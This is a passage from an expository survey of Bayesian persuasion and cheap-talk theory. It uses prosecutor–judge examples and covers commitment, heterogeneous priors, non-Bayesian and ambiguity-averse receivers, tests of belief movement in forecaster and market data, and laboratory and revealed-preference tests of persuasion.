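In cheap talk, messages do not directly affect payoffs and need not be true. A sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action will always choose the message that gives the highest payoff, so every message in use must give the same payoff. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that a distribution of posteriors can arise in equilibrium exactly when the posteriors average to the prior and some single sender payoff is possible at all of them. A payoff is possible at a posterior if the receiver can produce it by taking a best action or by randomising between equally good ones.

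This rules out any gain for the prosecutor. At least one posterior is 0.3 or lower, at which the judge acquits, so every message must give the prosecutor a payoff of 0.

More generally, the best value is the *quasiconcave envelope* of v evaluated at the prior. This envelope is the smallest function that is at least v everywhere and never dips between two higher points. With two states, the best value is the smaller of two numbers, the highest value of v at beliefs at or below the prior and the highest value of v at beliefs at or above it.

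In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank gets 1 if the lawmaker adopts the first reform, 2 for the second and 0 for neither. Let q be the probability that the second reform is good. The think tank's highest payoff over all beliefs with q ≤ 1/2 is 1, and its highest over all beliefs with q ≥ 1/2 is 2. Cheap talk can give the think tank the smaller of these, which is 1, while silence gives it 0.

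The think tank can't reveal the truth, because it would always recommend the second reform. Instead, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and one third of the time when it isn't. This recommendation raises q to 3/4, where the lawmaker is indifferent and adopts the reform half the time. Both recommendations are then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to depart from the plan.

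With commitment, the best split is still into 0 and 3/4, but the lawmaker always adopts the second reform at 3/4. The value is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. Without commitment, the think tank gets 2/3 less because the lawmaker has to respond less favourably to the message the think tank would most like to send.

The same construction works whenever the sender has a split in which every posterior gives them at least s, and s is more than they would get by staying silent. If a posterior gives the sender more than s, the sender can move it towards the prior until the receiver is indifferent and s becomes a possible payoff. The posteriors can still average to the prior if the one that moved closer gets more probability. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by making self-serving messages less informative. They also show that, with finitely many states and actions, at almost every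 prior the sender either gets the best possible outcome through cheap talk or would do strictly better with commitment.

If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, the sender must prefer, in each state, the message intended for that state, and payoffs can differ between messages. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) describes the possible payoffs geometrically, both for this case and for messages that directly lower the sender's payoff.

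A trusted mediator can relax the equal-payoff condition. The sender reports the state to the mediator, who then sends the receiver a message according to a fixed rule. The sender will report honestly if every report has the same *average* payoff, even if individual messages give the sender different payoffs. Corrao (2024) shows that mediation allows exactly the distributions of beliefs for which the sender's payoff is uncorrelated with the receiver's belief.

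A mediator doesn't help the prosecutor. The judge is never less willing to convict at a higher belief, so the conviction rate can be uncorrelated with the belief only if it is the same at every posterior, which again makes it zero. Corrao also proves that mediation achieves the full commitment value only when cheap talk already does.

### Is commitment a reasonable assumption?

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is a weaker assumption than it seems. The sender never wants to gather more evidence after seeing the result of the best signal, so a promise to stop is easy to keep. Even if the sender can hide results, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as with full commitment, provided that the receiver knows which signal the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reveals.

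Commitment can come from law, contracts, reputation or public procedures. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose the other evidence anyway. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and a soft-drink maker can run a taste test in public. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the prosecutor's commitment is incomplete, because an unexpected witness may come forward and the prosecutor must then report evidence that was never part of the plan.

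When the sender cannot commit to a signal, V(p) is still an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the two players gives the sender a larger gain.

Many real senders can commit only partly. Suppose that with probability ε the prosecutor can secretly rewrite the result of the investigation, and the judge knows this. A prosecutor who can rewrite the result will always report guilt. The prosecutor can compensate by planning a more accurate investigation. If ε is 0.2, the investigation should point to guilt for 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. The share of innocent defendants reported as guilty is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, as before, and the judge still convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

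This works, and the conviction rate stays at 60 per cent, as long as ε is at most 3/7. Above that, even a perfectly accurate investigation leaves the judge's belief below 0.5 after a report of guilt, so the conviction rate falls to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues find that the commitment value is robust to a very small chance of covert manipulation when that value doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties.

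### Different priors

Two people who start with different priors can both obey Bayes's rule, but each person's posteriors average to the prior only when weighted by that person's own probabilities. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, assume that both people consider the same states possible and agree on the probability of each message in each state. These message probabilities then cancel when we compare the two posteriors, which gives

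q_R(ω) = q_S(ω) r(ω) / Σ_ω′ q_S(ω′) r(ω′), where r(ω) = p_R(ω)/p_S(ω).

Here p_S and q_S are the sender's prior and posterior, and p_R and q_R are the receiver's. The formula doesn't involve the signal, so the sender's posterior determines the receiver's. A distribution of pairs of posteriors is possible if and only if every pair satisfies this formula and the sender's posteriors average to the sender's prior. Disagreement therefore doesn't give the sender more signals to choose from, but it changes what the sender expects from each signal.

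The sender can find the best signal by writing her payoff as a function of her posterior q_S and concavifying it. The height of the concavified function at her prior p_S is her highest achievable expected payoff. If the prosecutor's prior is 0.6 and the judge's is 0.3, the judge's belief reaches the 0.5 needed to convict when the prosecutor's reaches 7/9. The prosecutor therefore expects a conviction rate of at most 0.6/(7/9) = 0.771. The same signal is best when both have a prior of 0.3.

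The prosecutor expects this signal to raise the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.771 × 0.5 = 0.386 on average. The judge expects a conviction rate of 0.6 and no change in belief on average. Neither is making a mistake. One can check a claim like the prosecutor's by converting the judge's posteriors into the prosecutor's own, which here are 0 and 0.778. With weights of 0.229 and 0.771, they average to 0.6, the prosecutor's prior.

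*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. With full disclosure, for example, the prosecutor expects the judge's belief to average 0.6.

With three or more states, a sender can use disagreement to move the receiver's belief further from the sender's own. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a project's benefit to a government agency is 1, 1.5 or 2. A politician's prior over these values is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), so the politician expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat who will run the project has prior (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) and initially expects 1.7. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit they expect, and the politician wants as much effort as possible.

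The politician expects full disclosure to reduce average effort to 1.1, and so should avoid it. The best pilot study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. Otherwise, effort rises to 1.83, because the bureaucrat thinks a benefit of 2 is much more likely than a benefit of 1. The politician thinks the probability that the benefit isn't 1.5 is 0.9, and so expects average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat thinks this probability is only 0.6, and expects average effort to stay at 1.7.

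With a common prior, no study could raise average effort here. Alonso and Câmara prove that some signal helps the sender for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals the expected state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with the action and always responds to it.

### Receivers who do not follow Bayes's rule

Concavification also works for many receivers who update incorrectly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) identifies those whose belief after a message is a fixed function D(q) of the correct posterior q, regardless of which other messages the signal could have produced. D may depend on the prior. A receiver updates this way exactly when they react the same way to any two messages whose probabilities are in the same ratios across states.

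For such a receiver, the sender's payoff at the correct posterior q is the expected payoff, under q, from the action the receiver takes at belief D(q). The sender concavifies this function as usual, because the correct posteriors still average to the prior.

A conservative judge, for example, moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, so that

D(q) = χp + (1 − χ)q.

With χ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.3, the judge convicts when 0.03 + 0.9q is at least 0.5, which means q must be at least 0.522. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore 0.3/0.522, or 57.4 per cent.

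Another judge might give too little weight to the prior. Suppose this judge uses the square root of the prior odds, so a message that multiplies the odds of guilt by k leaves the judge with odds of k√(3/7). The judge convicts if k is at least 1.53, which takes the correct posterior only to 0.396. The three judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Correct posterior needed to convict | Best conviction rate | Judge's average belief |
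|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes's rule | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 |
| Conservative | 0.522 | 57.4% | 0.3 |
| Underweights the prior | 0.396 | 75.8% | 0.379 |

The conservative judge's beliefs still average to the prior, though each belief is wrong whenever the evidence is informative. The judge who underweights the prior moves from 0.3 to 0.396 after a message that contains no evidence. If this judge convicted at beliefs of 0.35 or higher, the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted by submitting an empty report. The sender therefore has to compare the best signal with sending no signal, which isn't always equivalent to sending an uninformative one.

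A more conservative receiver never helps a sender who cares only about the action, but de Clippel and Zhang show that conservatism can help a sender who also cares about the state. For example, an employee, Abe, wants to run a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. Running it gives him 1 if it is good and −2 if it is bad. His manager will give it to a bolder colleague if the manager's belief that it is good exceeds 0.8.

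With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best split of the prior is into 0 and 0.8, which gives him a payoff of 5/8 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25. If the manager is conservative with χ = 0.1, Abe can raise the correct posterior to 5/6 before the manager's belief reaches 0.8. His payoff rises to 3/5 × (5/6 − 2/6) = 0.3 because he can avoid more bad ventures without losing the job to his colleague.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that the sender never needs more messages than there are states. However, the sender may need more messages than there are actions, because merging two messages that lead to the same action can change what the receiver does. Merging them doesn't change the action if D maps straight lines to straight lines, as it does for a conservative receiver or one with a different prior.

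The method fails if the receiver's reaction depends on how the sender presents the evidence. Someone with *correlation neglect* treats copies of a report as independent reports. Suppose an investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and 95 per cent of innocent ones. This is very weak evidence, but if the prosecutor submits 17 copies of the result, a judge with correlation neglect multiplies the odds of guilt by (1/0.95)¹⁷, or about 2.39. The judge's belief rises from 0.3 to just over 0.5, so the judge convicts 96.5 per cent of defendants.

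A sender who doesn't know what mistakes the receiver makes can plan for the worst case. If the judge's belief may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the prosecutor can guarantee a conviction rate of 54.5 per cent by aiming for a correct posterior of 0.55.

### Ambiguous signals

A sender may also leave the receiver unsure how to interpret a message. An *ambiguous signal* is a set of possible signals with no probabilities assigned to them. After a message, the receiver has a set of posteriors, one for each possible signal, and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff across that set.

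*A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng, 2021) replaces Bayes plausibility with a looser condition. A list of sets of posteriors, each with a probability, is *verifiably Bayes plausible* if we can pick one posterior from each set so that they average to the prior. With two states and intervals of beliefs, the prior must lie between the average of the lower ends and the average of the upper ends. For example, with a prior of 0.3, the intervals from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8 can each have probability 1/2, because the lower ends average 0.25 and the upper ends average 0.6.

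Beauchêne, Li and Li showed that the best ambiguous signal can give the sender a higher value than the best ordinary signal. Their characterisation of that value was complicated, and Cheng later proved that a simpler method gives the same value. The method takes the highest payoff the sender can get at each belief q by choosing any set of posteriors that contains q, and then concavifies these payoffs.

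In the prosecutor's case, suppose the judge considers every probability of guilt from 0 to 0.6 possible. Convicting could then be wrong every time, and acquitting could be wrong 60 per cent of the time. The judge's safest choice is to toss a coin, which gives a just verdict half the time whichever probability is correct. The prosecutor can therefore get a conviction rate of 1/2 at any belief below 0.5. The adjusted payoff is 1/2 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and its concave closure at 0.3 is 0.8.

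To get close to this, the prosecutor first splits the prior into 0.01 and 0.5. The prosecutor then splits the lower posterior into 0 and 0.6, using two labels whose meanings may be swapped. Either label leaves the judge with every belief from 0 to 0.6. The judge convicts everyone at 0.5 and half of the others, or 79.6 per cent in total.

Only about half of these verdicts are just, compared with 70 per cent if the judge ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. A Bayesian judge, by contrast, does at least as well on average by acting on the evidence as by ignoring it.

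### States with probability zero

Under Bayes's rule, a state with prior probability zero still has probability zero after any message the person thought possible. After a message they thought impossible, the posterior is undefined because the rule requires dividing zero by zero.

In *Persuasion*, Galperti studies a receiver whose prior excludes some states the sender considers possible. The receiver keeps this prior if the evidence is consistent with any state it allows. Otherwise, the receiver adopts a new prior that includes the excluded states and updates it by Bayes's rule. The posterior can therefore give positive probability either to states the old prior allowed or to states it excluded, but never to both. The sender can hide an excluded state by sending the same message in that state and in one the old prior allows.

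A very small prior probability is therefore quite different from zero. In one of Galperti's examples, the sender thinks two states equally likely, while the receiver gives the second a probability of ε. The sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief in the second state ends between 1/3 and 2/3, 0 if it is lower and −1 if it is higher. If ε is 0.01, the sender can send a message always in the second state and 2 per cent of the time in the first. This message raises the receiver's belief from 0.01 to just over 1/3, and the sender expects to send it 51 per cent of the time.

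As ε approaches zero, the sender's best payoff approaches 1/2. When ε equals zero, no message can produce a belief between 1/3 and 2/3, because the receiver either keeps the old prior and stays at 0 or abandons it and moves to 1. The sender then does best by saying nothing, for a payoff of 0.

Galperti also considers a receiver with a list of fallback priors, who moves down the list until one gives the evidence positive probability. Having more fallbacks can help or hurt the sender.

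### Probabilities that add up only over finite lists

In standard probability theory, the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Some theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. Probabilities that meet only this weaker requirement are *merely finitely additive*, and with them the averaging rule can fail even for someone who updates on every message by Bayes's rule.

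Suppose a claim has prior probability 1/2 and an experiment produces a positive whole number. If the claim is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the claim is false, every number is equally likely. No countably additive distribution can make them all equally likely, but a finitely additive one can if it gives each number probability zero. Every number then has positive probability if the claim is true and zero probability if it is false, so the posterior is certain to be 1 even when the claim is false.

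*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) studies experiments of this kind, which are certain to raise a belief. The proof of the martingale property fails for them because it requires the probabilities of the messages to add up to one in each state. In the false state they add up to zero, even though some number always appears. With only finitely many possible results, the probabilities would add up to one in each state, and the posteriors would again average to the prior.

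## Testing whether recorded beliefs obey the rule

The averaging rule restricts what a person can expect to believe later, but a record shows only what they came to believe. A Bayesian who gives claims a probability of 5 per cent and then learns whether they are true should move to 100 per cent one time in twenty, so a single such move may not be a mistake. To judge how someone updates, we usually need many changes of belief and a quantity whose average we know.

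The simplest such quantity is the change in belief, which should average zero. Denain and Steinhardt imagine someone who forecasts Friday's rain each week and always gives 80 per cent on Monday and 20 per cent on Tuesday. After a few weeks we can tell that these forecasts are flawed without knowing whether it ever rained. But errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so someone who overreacts to both good and bad news may pass this test.

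A more sensitive test multiplies each change in belief by a number that depends only on earlier beliefs, then averages the products. For a Bayesian, the product still averages zero, because the expected change is zero whatever the earlier beliefs were.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build such a test from two quantities. The *movement* of a path is the sum of its squared changes. The *uncertainty* of a belief q is q(1 − q), which is zero at certainty and highest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. For one step, expanding the squares gives

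(q_{t+1} − q_t)² − [ q_t(1 − q_t) − q_{t+1}(1 − q_{t+1}) ] = (2q_t − 1)(q_t − q_{t+1}).

The left-hand side is the movement in that step minus the fall in uncertainty. The right-hand side is a change of belief multiplied by a number the person knows before the step, so it averages zero, and adding up the steps gives

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

If the person eventually learns the truth, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole path is p(1 − p), whatever the evidence is and however gradually it arrives.

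In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and considers the claim that both will land heads. The prior is 0.25, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
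| Average | | 0.1875 |

We need to square the changes before adding them up. The sum of their absolute sizes has no upper limit, even for a Bayesian, because enough tiny changes can add up to any total.

### How little one path can prove

Augenblick and Rabin describe a woman, Abigail, whose belief that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35 per cent to 54, 78 and then 44. Suppose they then win. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34² + 0.56², or about 0.52, which is more than twice the 0.23 we would expect from a Bayesian who starts at 35 per cent. This is still weak evidence that she isn't Bayesian, because we can conclude from Markov's inequality only that a Bayesian moves this much at most 44 per cent of the time.

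A single path of beliefs must show extreme movement to be strong evidence that someone is breaking the rule. From a prior of 0.5, Markov's inequality implies at most a 5 per cent chance that movement reaches 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07 with a longer proof, and their numerical calculations suggest that the true cutoff is near 1.31, which is still five times the expected movement.

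Too little movement in a single path is almost no evidence of an error. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he wins, a Bayesian observer's belief has climbed from 0.5 to 1 in many tiny steps, so the total movement is close to zero. This happens half the time. With 200 independent paths that start at 0.5 and end in certainty, both too little and too much movement become detectable. A Bayesian's total movement across these paths has an expected value of 50 and falls between 14.6 and 85.4 with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

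### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

For larger records, Augenblick and Rabin calculate movement minus the fall in uncertainty for every recorded change, and test whether the average is zero. They also divide average movement by the average fall. This ratio should be 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20 per cent too much movement. The usual margin of error is unreliable when nearly all the changes are tiny, as in the politician's campaign, so they recommend the test only for records with a total movement of at least 3.

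| Source of beliefs | Events | Recorded beliefs | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters, 2011–2014 | 291 | about 593,000 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | about 930,000 | 0.93 |
| Betfair betting market, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | about 7.4 million | 1.05 |

The 3,408 forecasters gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could update them at any time. The organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The excess movement in their forecasts is about four standard errors from zero, even after allowing for forecasters following the same news. It also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

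Careless reporting also increases movement, because a random error pushes the recorded belief away from the true one and the next report brings it back. But to explain all of the excess movement, these errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a belief of 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin find errors that large implausible.

FanGraphs, a baseball website, estimates a team's chance of winning after each play from the results of similar past situations. Its estimates moved 7 per cent less than the fall in uncertainty would justify. One possible reason is that the game has changed. If teams with a given late lead used to win 90 per cent of the time and now always win, the estimates for those teams are too low until the game ends.

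An algorithm can also be well calibrated and still fail the movement test, because calibration compares each belief with the outcome, while the movement test compares beliefs with one another. In the extreme case, a forecaster bases each forecast on only the latest piece of evidence. Each forecast comes true as often as it should, but the forecasts never settle.

The Betfair figures come from prices during sports matches, on the assumption that a price is a kind of collective belief. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the ratio fell to 1.01.

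### What too much or too little movement suggests

The one-step equation implies that beliefs move too much when they tend to drift towards 0.5, and too little when they tend to drift away from it. Several familiar errors cause such drifts. Suppose a person correctly gives a claim a probability of 0.2, then sees a message that is right 80 per cent of the time. The message supports the claim with probability 0.32.

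| How the person updates | Belief after support | Belief after opposition | Average belief | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Squares the likelihood ratio (overreaction) | 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.266 | 0.040 |
| Takes its square root (underreaction) | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.182 | −0.011 |
| Takes the square root of the prior odds (base-rate neglect) | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
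| Squares the prior odds (confirmation bias) | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.074 | −0.075 |

Augenblick and Rabin prove that the signs in the last column are the same for any correct prior other than 0.5 and any accuracy of the message, so the sign narrows the error to two candidates. In their simulation of 20 messages, each right 75 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.2 could come from raising each likelihood ratio to a power of about 1.2, or from raising the old odds to a power just below 0.95. A little forgetting has a large effect because the person forgets again with each message.

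To tell overreaction from base-rate neglect, we would have to know what a Bayesian would have believed, because overreaction leaves people too certain and base-rate neglect leaves them not certain enough. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for the volunteer forecasters, so the 20 per cent excess is good evidence that they made an error but poor evidence about which one.

### A wrong prior can look like a wrong rule

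Suppose someone gives many claims a probability of 0.8 and then learns the truth about each. Their uncertainty falls by 0.16 every time. If 80 per cent of the claims are true, the average movement is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which equals the fall in uncertainty. If only 60 per cent are true, the average movement is 0.28 and the ratio is 1.75, as if the person had overreacted. If 95 per cent are true, the movement is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.44, as if they had underreacted. In both cases the person applied Bayes's rule correctly to a bad prior. The ratio differs from 1 because the average movement depends on how often the claims are actually true, not on the probability the person gave them.

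The movement test may not detect a milder mistake about the prior. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 paths in which the right prior was 0.5 but the person started at 0.6. The movement test rejected Bayesian updating 6 per cent of the time, barely more than the 5 per cent expected for a true Bayesian, while a simpler test of whether the changes averaged zero rejected it 52 per cent of the time. When the person slightly neglected base rates, the movement test rejected it 70 per cent of the time and the simpler test 3 per cent, so it makes sense to run both.

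The movement test also does not detect some other errors. At a belief of exactly 0.5, the factor 2q − 1 is zero, so a person who always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass. A person who ignores half the evidence would also pass, since their beliefs are right for someone who never saw that half.

Opposite errors can also cancel, leaving a ratio near 1. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Augenblick and Rabin similarly report overreaction in earlier periods and underreaction in later ones in the Betfair data. A ratio near 1 is much more reassuring if it holds separately at each stage.

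The test also requires probabilities, not just forecasts of a quantity. A forecast of inflation can swing for years without breaking the averaging rule, because a tiny chance of a very large move in the opposite direction could balance each swing. For such forecasts, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance, so we must know how uncertain the forecaster was.

### Persuasion in the laboratory

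In experiments on persuasion, participants design the evidence, and researchers can compare their splits with the best one. Fréchette and colleagues had a computer draw a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender set the probability of each message for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. In the experiment, 384 students at New York University played 25 rounds with changing partners.

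The prior for red is 1/3 and the receiver's threshold is 1/2, so the best split is into posteriors of 0 and 1/2. The sender should report "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

Fréchette and colleagues made the sender's plan binding with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent. When it wasn't binding, the sender could secretly change it after seeing the ball. In half the sessions senders could send any message, and in the rest they could only report the true colour or stay silent. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make, which measures how much senders revealed, separately from any mistakes by receivers.

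| | Binding 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any message, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| No lying, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| No lying, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. But as commitment rose from 20 to 100 per cent, the change was only 68 per cent of the predicted size when senders could lie and 26 per cent when they couldn't. With full commitment, the outcome should have been the same whether or not senders could lie, but the outcomes clearly differed.

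The average split was nevertheless close to the best one. With full commitment and free choice of message, the average posterior for red was 0.53 when the ball was red and 0.23 when it was blue, compared with predictions of 0.50 and 0.25. Individual plans varied much more. In the version with 80 per cent commitment and free messages, about 46 per cent of plans resembled the prediction, while in 30 per cent the sender reported "red" whatever the colour, which gave the receiver no information.

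Fréchette and colleagues call this second pattern commitment blindness, because the sender plans as if the plan were not binding. Under the no-lying rule, the same mistake leads to full disclosure, which would explain why senders revealed too much under that rule and too little without it. We can't tell from the experiment whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

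The receivers understood commitment fairly well. When the plan was fully binding, they guessed red more often the higher the posterior it implied, and when it was binding only 20 per cent of the time, they hardly responded to it. Most seem to have had their own thresholds, though, rather than all switching at 1/2. Against such receivers a sender should aim for a posterior above 1/2, and the most profitable plan had a correlation of about 0.60. The actual correlation was 0.34, so senders who could lie would have earned more by being more honest.

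In *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022), Fréchette and colleagues describe a further treatment with 72 participants, in which different payoffs raised the receiver's threshold to 3/4. The best split is then into posteriors of 0 and 3/4, with a predicted correlation of 0.79, and senders did reveal more. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You used language models as senders and receivers, but measured how far opinions moved rather than whether beliefs averaged to the prior.

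### Looking for a persuader in someone's choices

Outside the laboratory, an analyst rarely knows what a sender wants or even whether there is one. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) gives a test that requires only the prior, the receiver's payoffs, and how often the receiver picks each option from each of several menus in each state. The sender's payoffs can depend in any way on the option and the state. However, the sender must strictly gain from any signal they use, because a sender who was indifferent to the outcome could explain almost any data.

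For each option, the analyst calculates a *revealed posterior*, the probability of each state among the cases where the receiver chose that option. These posteriors always average to the prior, so checking the average would be uninformative. The test relies on two other conditions instead.

The first, "No Improving Action Switches", requires each option to be best or tied for best on the menu at its revealed posterior. A judge fails it by acquitting a group of defendants of whom 60 per cent are guilty, because convicting them all would have been better.

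Mensch calls the second condition "No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals". It forbids certain rearrangements of the posteriors in which, across all menus, the receiver still chooses each option as often as before in each state, and the average belief within each menu stays the same. The forbidden ones sometimes leave the receiver at the prior in a menu where the sender had been using a signal. Any rearrangement that meets these constraints keeps the sender's total payoff the same, but a forbidden one would also have to lower it, because leaving the receiver at the prior is worth strictly less than the best signal.

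The courtroom example shows how strict this test is. With a prior of 0.3, suppose the revealed posterior for acquittals is 0.1. We can replace it with 0 in two thirds of those cases and 0.3 in the other third. The judge acquits at both beliefs, and the same numbers of guilty and innocent people go free, but in a third of these cases the judge's belief now stays at the prior, so the data fail the test. No sender, whatever their aims, could have found this investigation both optimal and strictly better than silence. In this example, even one acquittal of a guilty defendant is enough to fail the test, so ordinary mistakes could make the data fail even when the sender did persuade the judge.

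Data can also pass the test for each menu separately but fail it when the menus are combined. Mensch's example has two equally likely states, and q is the probability of one of them. Option a is worth 2 − 3q to the receiver, b is worth 1, and c is worth 3q − 1. The table shows six cases for each menu.

| Menu | Observed choices | Rearranged choices |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a at 1/3 (3 cases), c at 2/3 (3) | a at 0 (3), c at 1 (3) |
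| a, b | a at 0 (3), b at 1 (3) | a at 1/3 (3), b at 1/2 (2), b at 1 (1) |
| b, c | b at 0 (3), c at 1 (3) | b at 0 (1), b at 1/2 (2), c at 2/3 (3) |

Beliefs still average to 1/2 in every menu, and the receiver still chooses each option equally often in each state overall. But in the second and third menus, the receiver now stays at the prior in two cases out of six, so no single set of sender payoffs can explain all three menus.

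The analyst can do the check with a linear programme instead of searching through every possible rearrangement. As in Lipnowski and Mathevet's work, only the prior and the corners of the regions where each option is best matter. Finding the data is harder, because the analyst has to observe the same options on different menus and learn the true state afterwards. Mensch finds little work that tests persuasion outside the laboratory. The field studies Mensch cites, including one on quality scores for health insurance plans, assume a particular form for the sender's problem and estimate its parameters.
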